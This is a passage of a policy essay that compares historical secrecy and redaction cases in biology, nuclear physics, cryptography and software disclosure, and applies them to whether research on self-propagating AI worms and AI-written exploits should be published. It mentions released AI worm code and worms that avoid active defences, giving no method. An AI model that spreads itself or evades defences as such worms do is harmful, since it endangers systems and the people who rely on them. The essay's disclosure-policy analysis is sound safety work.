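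The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 for publication of the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. The majority now thought that nobody could immediately use the papers to do harm, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New field data also suggested that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance. And the majority feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding information that could protect them, and so would cooperate less on flu.

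The six dissenters thought Fouchier's altered virus looked about as dangerous as the original, and that the paper could therefore help someone do harm in the near future. They doubted that surveillance would benefit much, because natural viruses might evolve along a different path and existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. The disagreement was partly about values and partly about what the experiment had shown. Eighteen experts who had read the whole manuscript and questioned its author could not agree on how dangerous the virus was, so readers of a redacted version would have had little chance of judging the danger themselves.

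Even the majority wanted Fouchier to clarify the paper and leave out any further information that would let a reader build a virus with both properties. Kawaoka thought the board had changed its mind because it better understood why the work mattered for public health. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka's team explained that viruses already in circulation were only a few mutations away from spreading between mammals.

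Fouchier then faced the Dutch government, which did have legal power. Its officials held that sending the paper to an American journal was an export of sensitive technology, which required a licence under European rules against the spread of biological weapons. Fouchier argued that the rules exempted basic research, but he applied under protest and received the licence in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether such papers need a licence.

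Nobody is known to have misused either paper. The benefits are real but hard to measure. Laboratories that sequence flu viruses look for mutations that help the viruses infect mammals, and the two papers added to the list of known ones. Scientists were still checking for such mutations when H5N1 spread through American dairy herds in 2024. But there is no clear case of anyone stopping an outbreak because they found one of these mutations, so the dissenters' doubts about surveillance have held up fairly well.

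### A toxin nobody else could test

In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported what appeared to be the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. The bacterium that made it came from a baby with botulism. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and laboratories classify them by the antitoxins that neutralise them. No existing antitoxin seemed to work on this one, so they called it type H.

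The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to put gene sequences in a public database. It made an exception here, in case someone used the sequence to make the toxin before there was an antitoxin. The journal planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed, according to Branswell in *Scientific American*.

NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reported that Arnon had also been keeping the bacterium itself from other scientists. When officials from several federal agencies met Arnon in May 2012, they did not recommend withholding the sequence, according to Robert Tauxe of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They wanted the bacterium so that they could test the antitoxins in the national stockpile. The CDC had first asked for it in 2011. In September 2012 Michael Kurilla, an NIH official, warned Arnon in an email that without a live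 sample he would "simply declare defeat" on what might be a serious gap in the country's defences. The CDC did not receive the bacterium until January 2014.

Scientists outside the government had no more success. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School repeatedly asked for the sequence and, by Rummel's account, was told to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel said even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories identify patients poisoned by the new toxin. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years, said it was impossible to know whether type H was really new.

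One of the journal's reviewers had expected this and advised the team to wait a year or two and then publish everything. The reviewer agreed that the sequence was too risky to release immediately, but thought the paper had little value without it. Fouchier, who had fought to publish the bird flu work, also asked why the team was in a hurry. The editors answered that they had felt obliged to alert other scientists.

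Less than a year after receiving the bacterium, the CDC found that the stockpiled antitoxin protected mice. NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported the result that December. The toxin was a hybrid of two known types, and the part that antitoxins recognise was very similar to type A. Susan Maslanka, the first author of the CDC's formal paper, told CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service, that the Californian team had used an older antitoxin that may have been weaker, but she called this explanation a guess.

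The sequence became public on 11 December 2014, 14 months after the original papers. Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues had to sequence the bacterium again for *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060* (2014) because the Californian data were still closed. Most of the team worked at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Rummel was a co-author. The team knew from colleagues at the CDC that the antitoxin seemed to work, but nobody had yet published that result.

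The original alarm had some basis. *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA* (Pellett, Tepp and colleagues, 2016) confirmed with purified toxin that available antitoxins neutralised it, and found that it was less potent in mice than a common form of type A. But *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (Fan, Barash and colleagues, 2019) noted that neutralising it took about 500 times as much of the stockpiled antitoxin, so a single dose might not be enough for some patients. The toxin's name is still in dispute. Arnon's group still called it type H when it finally published its own complete genome of the strain in *Closed Genome Sequence of Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060 Type Bh* (Dover, Barash and colleagues, 2021).

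Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, thought the journal had handled the paper well because it had published the warning without the information an attacker would need. But he criticised the delay in sharing the bacterium and thought other researchers could have received the sequence under confidentiality agreements. He suggested giving such data to a neutral third party or setting a date for their release, to stop scientists from using secrecy against their competitors.

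Keim is right to separate the redacted paper from the refusal to share, because the refusal did more damage. The secrecy would have done the most harm if the stockpiled antitoxin really had been useless, which was the situation that was supposed to justify it. The CDC would have gone more than two years without being able to confirm that the antitoxin didn't work, while one state laboratory worked on an antidote.

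### A threat model for poisoned milk

*Analyzing a Bioterror Attack on the Food Supply* (Wein and Liu, 2005) is the closest of these cases to a paper on self-propagating AI, because it was a threat model. Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford, and Yifan Liu, a graduate student, did no laboratory work. They used a mathematical model of a botulinum toxin release into the milk supply of a single processing plant, and estimated that attackers who could get enough toxin could poison several hundred thousand people. Wein wanted stronger pasteurisation, and binding security rules instead of voluntary guidelines.

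The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) was due to publish the paper in May 2005. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the US health department, asked it not to, calling the paper a "road map for terrorists". He objected to its detail about weak points in the supply chain and its precise information about doses, according to HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*. The journal held the paper for about a month while Academy officials met with the government. McCook's *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all* reported that the journal then printed it "as originally accepted".

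The delay kept very little secret. Journalists already had advance copies, and Wein summarised the conclusions in the *New York Times* on 30 May. Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons scholar at the University of Maryland, found that anyone could get the paper within a day or two. His account appears in the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*.

Bruce Alberts, then president of the Academy, defended publication in an editorial. He argued that the paper would not teach a terrorist anything useful about the minimum amount of toxin, and that everything else important was already on the web. He also argued that open analysis could make the country safer, because other scientists would challenge it and because an informed public and state governments could help get every dairy to adopt better pasteurisation. In *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005), Wein said that publicity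 puts pressure on policymakers who are slow to act.

Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association thought the argument that terrorists already knew all this was too narrow, because attackers could include copycats and disturbed people who would never have had the idea themselves. Alberts had estimated *r*, the chance of getting the information anyway in the earlier formula, for a determined terrorist who was looking for it. It would be much lower for someone who was not looking. A spokesman for the health department also pointed out that the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with the consequences if Alberts was wrong.

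Officials and editors argued about whether the paper was too dangerous to print, but few people asked whether it was correct. Leitenberg did, and concluded that Wein and Liu had greatly overestimated what terrorists could do. Wein and Liu acknowledged that three of their main inputs were each uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Leitenberg reasoned that if each could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, the combined error could reach a factor of a billion, and the attack might not kill anyone.

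A billion is the extreme case, in which all three inputs are wrong in the same direction. Leitenberg also thought the paper contradicted itself by claiming a reasonable estimate of the number of victims but a poor one of how much toxin an attack would need. The two claims are compatible, because the number of people who drink the milk limits the number of victims. But Leitenberg was right about the more important point. Without a good estimate of how much toxin an attack needs, we can't use the model to judge whether any real group could carry one out.

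Secrecy was one cause of the errors. Wein and Liu had used data on how heat affects the toxin in other foods. Detlefsen reported that government studies of milk, some from the 1950s and others more recent, had found pasteurisation much more effective, but admitted that none of these studies were public. The FDA had raised the threat with the dairy industry in 2002, and companies had been working on it quietly since. According to Leitenberg, people who attended Wein's early talks had told him about improvements in pasteurisation. The government told Academy officials about them on 7 June, yet the journal did not ask for a revision. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) reported that Wein later conceded the estimates might need to be lowered.

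Publishing the inputs let Leitenberg find the faults, but it didn't ensure that the paper's readers would hear about them. Leitenberg and a colleague offered PNAS a three-page critique to print alongside the paper. The editor replied that the journal had no letters section but they could submit a full article. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* did not print the critique either, and *Nature* did not reply.

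Accounts of the industry's response conflict. Dairy groups said they had acted before the paper came out. But a later study says some processors raised their temperatures or heating times in response to the paper, according to the abstract reproduced in barfblog's *Responding to bioterror concerns by increasing milk pasteurization temperature*. Both could be true of different companies. The study estimated that higher temperatures would increase deaths from listeriosis, a foodborne infection, so a defence against an attack that never came may have done harm.

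The FDA's experience suggests a better way to share a threat model with the people who need it. The agency's first detailed assessments of weak points in food production were classified, so factory owners could not readily see them. The FDA then taught companies the method so they could assess their own plants. This was more useful to them than the agency's conclusions, and it did not require publishing a list of targets.

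Leitenberg thought exaggerating the threat could be more dangerous than publishing technical detail. In a 1999 message that US forces later captured in Afghanistan, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were easy to make. Redacting the doses from a paper like Wein and Liu's would do nothing to stop it from drawing attackers' attention in this way. Stating honestly how hard the attack would be might do more, and would also help defenders set priorities.

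### Two rebuilt viruses and a warning about mirror life

In October 2005 American scientists published the complete genome of the 1918 flu virus, which had killed tens of millions of people, and described how they had reconstructed the virus. The NSABB reviewed the work shortly before publication and supported full release. Critics called the genome a recipe for a weapon. Supporters expected it to show what had made the virus so deadly, and other laboratories used it to study this and to test vaccines. A 2010 study found that the vaccine for the 2009 flu pandemic protected mice against the 1918 virus.

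In 2018 a Canadian team published its synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from manufactured DNA. The team hoped the work would lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics thought the benefit was too small to justify showing that someone could recreate smallpox in a similar way. Redacting the paper could have protected only the technical details, because the press had already reported the synthesis in 2017.

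The warning about mirror life came much earlier in the technology's development. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules that make up all known life, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. On 12 December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists called for a halt to efforts to create them and released a 299-page technical report, as Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* recounts. They believed nobody would be able to make one for at least a decade, so there was no working method to withhold.

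The warning seems to have changed what scientists and funders are willing to do. Some of its signatories had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they do not think anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, and that several American funders have ruled out paying for it. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, according to ECOticias. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct, followed by regulation of the key enabling technologies.

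None of this is binding, and the science has continued. WHO (2026) says scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria, which seems to conflict with the signatories' view unless it refers to the components. In March 2026, a United Nations advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life "is growing", as quoted by BBC Science Focus. Researchers also disagree about how much of the research to stop, since mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs. The chemist Ting Zhu discussed this question in *Nature* in September 2025.

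An early warning has fewer downsides than a late one because it gives attackers nothing they can use soon, and scientists who have not yet spent years on the work find it easier to give up. It is too late to warn this early about AI worms, but it may still be possible for features that nobody has yet added to them, such as reliable ways to avoid active defences.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Did the detail stay secret? | Did those who needed it get it? | Could others check the science? | Did secrecy plausibly prevent harm? |
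|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu | For five to six months after the board's request | Only a few people at closed meetings, until full publication | Yes, after publication | Unknown |
| Type H toxin | For 14 months | Not in time: the CDC waited more than two years for the bacterium | Not until 2014 | Probably very little |
| Poisoned milk | No, copies circulated almost at once | Government and industry already had their own analyses | Yes, but the journal did not print the main critique | No |
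| 1918 flu | No redaction | Yes | Yes | No secrecy to judge |
| Horsepox | No redaction | Yes | Yes | No secrecy to judge |
| Mirror life | No working method to hide | Yes, years in advance | Yes, and the debate continues | No secrecy, though the warning itself may have helped |

None of the attempts at secrecy clearly passed all four tests. This is weak evidence against redaction in general, because the bird flu plan never went into effect and the request to withhold the milk paper came after copies had already circulated. None of the cases combined an early decision with a working way to share the details. The type H case came closest, and it failed mainly because one laboratory controlled both the information and the means of checking it.

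The lack of known misuse is also weak evidence that full publication was safe. If publishing the bird flu papers created a 5% chance of misuse every year, the chance of seeing none in the 14 years since 2012 would still be about 49% (0.95^14). At 0.5% a year, it would be about 93%, and even that risk might outweigh the benefits if misuse caused a pandemic. A secret weapons programme could also have used the papers without outsiders noticing.

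The type H sequence has been public for 12 years without known misuse, but that doesn't show that withholding it was pointless. By the time it came out, government scientists knew that the antitoxin worked, so an attacker had less to gain from it than Barash and Arnon had feared.

If several years pass without anyone adapting the code that Palisade and the AgentWorm team have released, that could be better evidence that releasing it was safe than the same quiet period would be in biology. Many more people can run a program than can grow a dangerous virus, and a worm that spreads widely is hard to hide. Only a few months have passed since the releases.

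## Did secrecy work in nuclear physics, cryptography and software security?

American physicists kept their most important work on nuclear fission out of the journals from mid-1940 until after the Second World War, far longer than biologists kept anything secret in the cases above. They began without a government order. Cryptographers, who design and break codes, accepted a milder system in the 1980s, in which a government agency read some papers before publication and objected to very few. Software security researchers who find a flaw now usually give the company responsible a few months to fix it before publishing the details.

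### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

The physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear weapons in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts how he realised that if a particle striking an atomic nucleus released two more, those could strike other nuclei and start a chain reaction. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought a chain reaction unworkable, and the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind would not have produced one.

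The discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 made a chain reaction much more plausible. It would work only if a splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on chain reactions secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming it would happen and preparing for it.

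Only physicists at Columbia and Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris were then doing the crucial experiment, which tested whether fission releases neutrons. Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February 1939 but asked for nothing definite, saying only that he would send a cable if physicists in New York agreed on secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French team announced in *Nature* that fission does release them.

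Szilard's allies then came close to an agreement. German troops invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and a few days later Fermi reluctantly asked the *Physical Review* to delay Columbia's papers. At the end of the month, the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Scientists would send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay publishing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted that the work could be kept secret.

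Joliot refused because he believed in open science and his team feared losing credit, and then funding, if others published first. The French also doubted that everyone would obey a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees loosely connected to the Columbia group. A press report made matters worse by wrongly suggesting that the Washington group had already published the French result. According to Weart, the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had proposed it.

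On 22 April the French team published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. A British physicist warned his government, and German scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. The paper may also have encouraged Soviet research. Joliot was probably right that the secret could not have lasted long, but his paper shows that a finding can speed up rival programmes even when its main estimate is wrong.

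### The graphite measurement

Scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but American journals continued. In February 1940, Szilard held back a paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold a thesis. Szilard also suggested paying young physicists who gave up the chance to build a reputation. The government committee he approached did almost nothing, and an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

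The most consequential secret was that carbon absorbs extremely few neutrons. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's absorption, and the result meant that graphite, a form of carbon, could work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist who had earlier given up on secrecy as hopeless, asked him to.

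German scientists made their own measurements later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water instead, but never obtained enough. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

This is the best evidence in any of these fields that withholding one detail hindered an adversary. The measurement was difficult, and a capable rival got it wrong, so *r*, the chance of obtaining the detail anyway, was well below 1. But even with a reactor, Germany would have needed a huge wartime industrial effort to build a bomb. The historian Mark Walker also argues that German officials learned that purer graphite might work and rejected it as too expensive. If so, the American figure might have changed their priorities, but it would not have been entirely new information.

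The secrecy also hurt allies. French scientists who escaped to Britain in 1940 remained committed to heavy water, and the British followed their lead. Weart notes that the American measurement could have led them to a different approach too. Szilard's original plan included a way to share manuscripts with friendly laboratories, but no such arrangement existed when one university kept the secret on its own.

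### How physicists enforced the silence

Authors can't withhold a dangerous detail if they don't recognise it as one. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper explaining how a reactor could turn the common form of uranium into a new element that would itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. A few weeks later, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process because they had not seen its connection with fission.

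Protests over the Berkeley paper came from as far away as Britain. They helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a review system. Breit used his position on a committee of the National Academy of Sciences to write to journal editors, who agreed to send him papers on fission. A group of physicists then read the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and circulated the sensitive ones among a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks he controlled American publication on fission, long before the United States entered the war.

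Breit succeeded partly because France was collapsing and few physicists still thought secrecy absurd. He also had the backing of a respected institution and only a few journals to persuade. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through the office of John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*. That journal did not publish the discovery of plutonium until several months after the bombing of Nagasaki, according to an article karvind quotes in *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*.

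Withholding papers also gave information away. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals and found that papers on fission had disappeared. From this alone he correctly inferred that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. Spies had already told Moscow about British work on a bomb, so it is hard to say how much the letter mattered.

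A redacted paper avoids this problem because it discloses that something is missing. An author who withheld an entire paper on self-propagating AI would probably attract less notice than the physicists did, unless a group of well-known teams stopped publishing at once. Breit's system would be much harder to repeat now that researchers can post papers without going through an editor.

### The hydrogen bomb article

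Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a classified document.

The government invoked the Act in 1979 to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), an Office of Technology Assessment report for Congress, describes Morland's sources as declassified and publicly available. A federal judge nevertheless issued a preliminary injunction against publication. Then a newspaper printed similar information, and the government asked the court to lift the injunction (Pierce, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, 1984). The appeal court dismissed the case without deciding whether the injunction had been constitutional.

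If one writer could work out the design from public sources, others could too, so *r* was already fairly high. Officials still had reason to worry, since someone who assembles scattered facts can save an attacker a lot of work. But suing drew attention to the article and suggested that Morland had got something right. Even if a court order delays one publisher, others who have worked out the same design can still publish it.

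### Cryptographers under pressure

Congress never passed a similar law for cryptography. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, had little competition in the field. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the ideas behind public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. The NSA regarded the technique as classified, although it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had found it without classified help, according to an internal agency history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014).

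In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only a home address, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that an upcoming symposium might break arms export law, which covered cryptography. Hellman, at Stanford, asked the university's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice. Schwartz thought publication was legal and promised that the university would defend Hellman, but added that "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you." On 10 October, Hellman presented two students' work with them beside him on stage. Nobody prosecuted them. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

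Hellman had earlier tried to avoid trouble by asking NSA staff which research areas to leave alone. They understandably would not tell him, since a list of dangerous topics would have been useful to foreign governments. But without that information, he could not follow the agency's wishes even where he might have agreed with them. Reviewers of papers on self-propagating AI could face the same difficulty, because explaining a requested deletion may reveal why the detail matters.

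The government also used patent law. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device and received a secrecy order. If he disclosed the invention's principles to anyone but federal agents, he risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason and no end date. After protests and press coverage, the government withdrew it in June 1978. Secrecy orders sometimes came too late to conceal anything. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* describes how the government imposed one on three Israeli computer scientists who had already presented their work at conferences, then lifted it.

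In May 1978 the Justice Department advised that it was unconstitutional to use arms export rules to stop private researchers from publishing their ideas. Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, sought a new law, but the bill was "dead on arrival", according to the agency's own history. Inman then turned to persuasion.

### Voluntary review by the NSA

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education set up a nine-member study group in 1980 that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it had never sought the security clearances required to see the evidence and so could not judge how much secrecy the country needed.

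In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it requested. An author who objected could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to follow the result. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge of real code systems, and feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

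Wallerstein counted about 46 reviewed papers by 1982. The NSA thought two had implications for national security, and everyone involved accepted how those concerns were resolved. By 1984 authors had submitted about 200 papers, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The NSA had challenged nine of them. Authors modified six and withdrew three.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with Pierce's 1984 statement that the system had failed, which quoted a description of it as "all but officially ignored" by researchers. Cryptographers had been publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, so 200 submissions in about three years would be a large share of the field's work, even if the field was growing quickly. The quotation came from a book published in 1982, when the system was new, so it may have been out of date.

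Accounts also differ on how the system ended. Inman recalled that people used it for about a decade before it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. But the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reported that the procedure "remains in effect", that the NSA had requested only a few changes, and that research appeared to have suffered no lasting harm. Perhaps the NSA kept the procedure open long after most authors had stopped using it.

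The NSA's review of cryptography papers was manageable in 1982 because there were only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together. The NSA also understood their papers as well as anyone, and few papers worried it. Wallerstein warned that other fields lacked these features, and cryptography's own research community was already becoming larger and less close-knit. Banks and other businesses wanted encryption, and researchers abroad could publish without consulting an American agency. When *Scientific American* described the RSA encryption system in 1977, about 7,000 people wrote to request the technical report.

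We can't judge how much harm review prevented from the small number of objections, because nobody outside the agency knows what the withdrawn papers would have revealed. Review could also come too late, because the NSA and the journal received a paper at the same time. NSA officials worried that a journal might print a "blockbuster" paper before they had finished reading it. A team that posts its own results online would leave reviewers even less time.

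Participation was less voluntary than it looked. Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, twice told scientists that the government might impose restraint if they did not practise it themselves, according to The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* (1982). In 1982, the Defense Department forced organisers to withdraw about 100 unclassified papers from an optical engineering meeting. Earlier experience suggests that threats matter less than clear and limited requests. Pierce cites a voluntary press code that failed in the First World War because publications that had not joined printed the information. In the Second World War, the press generally complied with a narrow code that named specific kinds of military information.

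The NSA also had a conflict of interest. It wanted to keep American communications secure and to read foreign ones, and the same papers could affect both. While the government was choosing a standard encryption system in the 1970s, the agency tried to have the system's keys shortened from 64 bits to 48, which would have made them much easier to crack, and it settled for 56. Researchers had reason to suspect that the agency, as a reviewer, might judge a paper dangerous because it gave ordinary people good encryption.

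Inman later told Stanford Magazine that foreign governments had adopted the new methods more slowly than he had expected, so the damage to intelligence was smaller than he had feared. He said that if he were deciding again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies and government. Hellman says he would still have done most of what he did, but he admits that his ego drove his decision to fight the agency.

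Openness turned out well in cryptography because the disputed papers mostly taught people how to protect information. In December 2026, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in existing cryptography without publishing their methods. A paper explaining how to build an AI worm is closer to research on those weaknesses than to Hellman's work, because few hospitals or banks would be safer for having a copy of the worm's harness.

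### From the Morris worm to coordinated disclosure

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that spread through thousands of computers on the early Internet. Teams at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology decompiled it, turning the program back into code that people could read. They shared what they learned about the flaws and how to fix them, but withheld the decompiled code because many machines were still vulnerable and someone could have released an altered copy.

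Their choice resembles the Toronto team's with its worm, but it was easier to make. Defenders had a short list of flaws to fix, and the analysts could describe them all without printing a working program. Copies of the worm were also on machines across the country, so withholding the code could only make misuse less convenient. The US Defense Department soon funded CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, to help organisations respond to such incidents and to pass reports of flaws to software makers.

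Many researchers came to think that software makers ignored flaws reported in private. In the 1990s they increasingly practised full disclosure, which meant publishing the details of a flaw and sometimes a working exploit. This put pressure on software makers and let users protect themselves, but it also gave attackers the information before any patch existed. Coordinated disclosure is meant to keep the pressure and remove most of the attackers' advantage by giving the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) a private warning and a deadline.

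Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has one of the best-known sets of deadlines, its *90+30 policy*.

| What happens after Project Zero reports a flaw | When it publishes the details |
|---|---|
| The vendor releases a patch within 90 days | 30 days after the patch |
| The vendor gets a 14-day extension and releases a patch in that time | Day 120 |
| The vendor has no patch ready in time | Day 90 |
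| Attackers are already using the flaw, and the vendor patches it within 7 days | 30 days after the patch |
| Attackers are already using the flaw, and the vendor gets a 3-day extension and releases a patch in that time | Day 37 |
| Attackers are already using the flaw, and the vendor has no patch ready in time | Day 7 |

The 30 days after a patch give users time to install it. This rule does not address an earlier delay that Willis (2025) describes, when a supplier has fixed a component but the companies that build it into their products have not yet passed the fix on to users. Project Zero responded by publishing the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline within a week of each report, without describing the flaw (Schneier, 2025). Companies that depend on the product then know to expect a fix, though attackers also learn a little about where to look.

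A disclosure deadline works only if vendors believe it will be enforced. Google Project Zero (2019), in an FAQ it has since updated, says it extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, or about 0.5%. It also reports that one vendor responded 40% faster after seven years and another began issuing security updates twice as often. The team chose these examples itself, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the deadlines.

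### Does publishing a flaw speed up patches or attacks?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT and the security site SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors patched disclosed and undisclosed flaws. It found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, raising a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch from 1% to 2.5% would cut the median wait from 69 days to 28.

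Attackers also respond to disclosure. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) examines attacks on decoy computers. When a vendor patched a flaw that was not yet public, attacks on that flaw rose sharply and then declined. Such a patch therefore puts users at greater risk until they install it. Patching a flaw that was already public, by contrast, reduced attacks.

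*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), by Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra, compared software flaws that researchers disclosed fully with flaws whose details went to vendors first. Full disclosure made attacks start earlier and reach more of the potential targets, but it did not increase the total number of attacks. The effect was greater when researchers reported many flaws at once, perhaps because defenders were too busy to deal with them all.

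Together, these studies support a private warning followed by a firm deadline, but they are less useful for choosing the deadline's length. None randomly assigned flaws to disclosure policies, and researchers may choose full disclosure more often for certain kinds of flaw or for vendors with a bad record. The studies also predate AI models that can write exploits, so they probably underestimate how fast attackers respond today.

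### The leak behind WannaCry and NotPetya

The NSA instead developed exploits for some of the flaws it found and kept them secret for its own use, so the software's makers could not fix the flaws. After the Shadow Brokers leaked several of these exploits in April 2017, attackers used them in WannaCry in May and NotPetya in June.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both could have been much worse, and worst-case versions could plausibly have cost around $100 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's builders designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, though it spread well beyond.

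Microsoft had released a patch for the main flaw in March, a month before the leak, but many organisations had not installed it. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, users would have had much longer to update. The agency gained intelligence by keeping the flaw secret, so its decision was a trade-off rather than simple carelessness. But the public had no say in that decision and suffered much of the harm when the secret leaked.

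The leak matters for anyone who stores a working AI worm, because redacting a paper protects nobody if thieves can take the code from the team's repository. Under coordinated disclosure, a flaw becomes less dangerous with time because vendors work on a fix while the details are secret. But if an exploit's maker tells nobody about the flaw, the stored exploit remains just as dangerous until someone else finds it. A worm's harness also remains just as dangerous if nobody improves defences while it is kept secret.

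### How AI changed disclosure in 2026

Coordinated disclosure assumes that finding a flaw and writing an exploit take skilled people a long time. Halstead and Righetti report that in 2025, when they surveyed experts and superforecasters, AI models were already good at finding flaws but weak at turning them into exploits. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos was much better at writing exploits. The median expert had expected AI to help a quarter of moderately skilled hackers build elite exploits by 2031, and the median superforecaster by 2029, but both dates now look too late.

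So far, practice has changed most clearly in access to the models, not in disclosure deadlines. When Halstead and Righetti wrote their report, Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards against hacking. Google Project Zero still gives vendors 90 days to fix flaws. Its *Reporting Transparency* page, updated on 3 November 2026, lists flaws reported to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January.

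A 90-day disclosure deadline may become harder to justify as AI improves. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 0.2% chance each day of finding a flaw that a researcher has reported privately. Their chance of finding it within 90 days is about 16%. If AI raised the daily chance to 1%, the 90-day chance would be about 60%. A delay that protects users at one level of AI ability can therefore leave them exposed at another. A shorter deadline would help only if vendors could also write and test patches faster, perhaps with the same AI models.

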